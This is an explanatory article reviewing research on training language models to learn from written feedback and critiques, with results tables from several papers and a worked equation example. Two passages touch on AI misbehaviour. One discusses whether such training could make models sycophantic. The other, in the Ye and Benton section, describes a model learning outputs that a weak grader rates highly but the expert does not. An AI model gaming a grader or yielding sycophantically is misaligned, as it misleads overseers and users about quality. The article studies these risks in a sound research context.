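Fine-tuning CodeGen-Mono to revise code required examples of good revisions. Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind use reinforcement learning instead of such examples. They argue that learning from feedback is a distinct skill that developers can train, rather than one that emerges by itself.

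In tests where a teacher model commented on existing models' wrong answers, GPT-5 and the larger Gemini 2.5 models generally did best, but even they left many problems unsolved.

The training uses the same kind of conversation. A student model attempts a problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments without revealing the solution, and the student tries again. The student gets a reward of 1 if it answers correctly within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. Because the teacher can see the solution, it can be a copy of the student, so the method doesn't need a more capable model or human critiques.

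The paper mainly compares training on conversations with ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answering correctly without any conversation. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate course, single-turn training only slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in conversations with a teacher. Training on conversations brought its results close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude larger.

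Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, also improved. The two kinds of training gave about the same results after a single attempt, but the version trained on conversations pulled further ahead with each round of comments. That version also made better use of comments on code, though it had practised only on mathematics. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with Klissarov's, describe such experiments in more detail in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. They trained the model on conversations of at most four turns, but it kept improving for up to ten. Single-turn training still fell behind as the conversations went on, even with four times as many attempts per problem to match the amount of text generated.

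Cook and colleagues also found that a student could learn to use feedback almost as well from a copy of itself as from a stronger teacher, although a stronger teacher did help when the model was tested. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, which is closer to ILF's approach, worked less well than reinforcement learning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's training in mathematics carried over to three other kinds of problem when it again had a teacher:

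| | Untrained | Single-turn training | Training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

The average rose by 7 points, but two-thirds of that came from the linguistic puzzles. The other two gains were 3 to 4 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The scores also don't show how the model did before the teacher's first comment, so some of the improvement may come from better first attempts. But single-turn training left the average unchanged, which makes this less likely.

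Klissarov and colleagues then tested the same model on ten tasks without a teacher, such as finding a way through a maze and playing Wordle. The version trained on conversations scored best on seven of them and gained about 5 points on average over the untrained model. On Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code, its score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. Single-turn training lowered the score more, to 12.2%. The smaller drop could be chance, but editing code is more like revising a draft than playing Wordle is, so the drop is a reason for caution about how widely the skill transfers.

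### Could this training make models sycophantic?

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call in-context plasticity, a greater readiness to change an answer in response to new information. They ask whether this plasticity might also encourage sycophancy but don't test for it.

There is good reason to worry that training only on valid criticism could make models worse at resisting pressure. The teacher speaks only after a wrong answer, and the conversation ends once the student is right, so the student never has to defend a correct answer against a mistaken objection. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, models trained only to resist pressure had the opposite problem and often became worse at accepting evidence.

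One of the paper's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell stubbornness from good judgement. The problem is to find how a solution of this equation behaves when *x* − *t* is very large:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *u*² ∂*u*/∂*x* = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² − (*x* − *t*)⁻²

Without training on conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered −1/(*x* − *t*) and repeated this after each of the teacher's comments, which the paper presents as disregarding the feedback. The trained version gave the same first answer but eventually changed it to 1 + 1/√(*x* − *t*), which the checker accepted.

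But the repeated answer satisfies the equation to leading order. If *z* = *x* − *t* and *u* = −1/*z*, the largest term on each side is −1/*z*². The paper leaves out part of the problem, and the missing part may contain a condition that rules this answer out. If it doesn't, the teacher was objecting to a valid solution, and the untrained model had good reason to keep it.

A safer version of the training would have the teacher sometimes object to correct answers and reward the student for keeping them. This would resemble ReCrit's rewards, except that the teacher would make a specific argument.

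### What models learn from "try again"

A model can improve over several turns even if the feedback contains no explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) test this in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They first show that single-turn reinforcement learning can make a model repeat itself. On about 70% of the problems that one trained model failed in all five turns, it gave exactly the same answer every time.

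They found a similar pattern in models that others had trained. The share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two models were trained with different methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether size made a difference.

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition by how strongly the training concentrates a model's answers. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*), the chance that two independent attempts agree is

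Σ *q*(*y*)²

The more often a model gives one answer, the more likely it is to repeat that answer in every turn. For example, a model that ignored the conversation and gave a particular wrong answer 95% of the time would give it in all five turns 77% of the time. Repeating an answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model considered the feedback and rejected it.

To counteract this, the researchers let models make several attempts at each problem during training, giving them only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. In one set of experiments, they also gave smaller rewards for later successes and penalized repeated answers. The table shows the share of math problems that models solved within five attempts.

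| Model | Single-turn training | Training with "try again" | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.8% | 83.6% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.7% | 88.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.1% | 93.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9% | 64.8% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.7% | 92.2% | 41% |

All five models improved, and Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 14% over single-turn training. The single-turn models made five independent attempts, so extra tries don't explain the gain. The trained models seem to have learned to use their earlier failures to look for a different answer.

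However, "try again" gives a model no information except that its answer is wrong. Trying something different helps when a model is stuck, but it is a much simpler skill than acting on a critique. MMLU's questions are multiple choice, so eliminating options may also explain part of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's rise from 66.8% to 85.2% on them.

The repetition could help explain why models in Feedback Friction kept returning to the same wrong answers, and why tuned models in MINT usually gained less from comments than pretrained ones. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and MINT's tuned models had instruction or preference tuning rather than reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

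### Does critique use come from scale or from training?

Training on feedback can improve a small model's ability to use critiques without increasing its size. CodeGen-Mono's repair rate rose from 2% to 19% after training on 44 corrected programs. Results from Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also support this. The size at which a model can revise usefully therefore depends on how its developers train it, so GPT-3's results can't set a minimum for other models.

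The evidence also doesn't show that size stops mattering once a model has the right training. Larger Gemini models used feedback better before any special training. Flash nearly caught up with Pro after training on conversations, but Klissarov and colleagues didn't give Pro the same training, which might have restored its lead. Liu and colleagues trained several sizes in the same way, and in both families the larger models solved more problems and recovered a larger share. But those models were also better at mathematics, and the recovered share tends to rise with the starting score even when models only retry.

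The two views are compatible if size mainly affects whether a model can make a correction, and training affects how readily it tries. Training on conversations can teach a model to reconsider an assumption when a teacher questions it, but probably can't teach it the mathematics it then needs.

For alignment, the scale view would imply that ILF works only for developers with very large models. Researchers with less computing power couldn't use it on their own models or study its failures. But developers could expect the method to improve as their models grew, without doing anything special.

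If models can be trained to use critiques, a small model can be a useful reviser, but developers have to maintain the skill deliberately because single-turn training on checkable problems may otherwise leave a model less willing to change its answers. Practice in mathematics also may not make a model much better at following criticism of its behaviour. Two of the ten tasks that Klissarov and colleagues used without a teacher involved users' preferences. Training on conversations raised the score for eliciting preferences from 29.3% to 32.5% and for recommending movies from 69.3% to 69.6%. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they have only shown that their method works where a program can check the answer, and that subjective tasks will need more nuanced rewards.

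ILF has a similar difficulty with such tasks. If a critique is that an answer is misleading, no unit test can select an honest revision. A developer would need people or a model to judge the revisions, and model judges can miss the corrections that feedback produced. A better reviser would produce fewer bad revisions, but the model would still learn from whichever ones the judges selected.

### Using critiques without a reviser

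Written feedback can also train a model that never revises anything. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use critiques to improve a *reward model*, which grades the outputs of the model in training. They train Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. The reward model starts as a copy of the model in training, and a stronger Claude model stands in for the human expert.

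Training against a weak grader works at first, but the model eventually learns to produce outputs that the grader rates highly but the expert doesn't. Ye and Benton therefore collect new critiques from the expert during training and use them to update the grader. They measure each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, where 100% means doing as well as training on the expert's own scores throughout.

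| Grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No expert critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques used to write its instructions | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 80–100% | 100% |

Putting the expert's guidance in the prompt helped Qwen somewhat but gave Haiku no advantage over the original grader. Fine-tuning on the critiques worked much better for both. For Qwen, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training on the expert's scores, and the full improvement with three times fewer. The written explanations mattered, because a grader that learned only from the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update.

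An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore benefit from written feedback even if it revises poorly. The method still requires thousands of critiques, and in these experiments the expert was a language model, which could supply them cheaply. Human experts might be less consistent and would be slower. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method.
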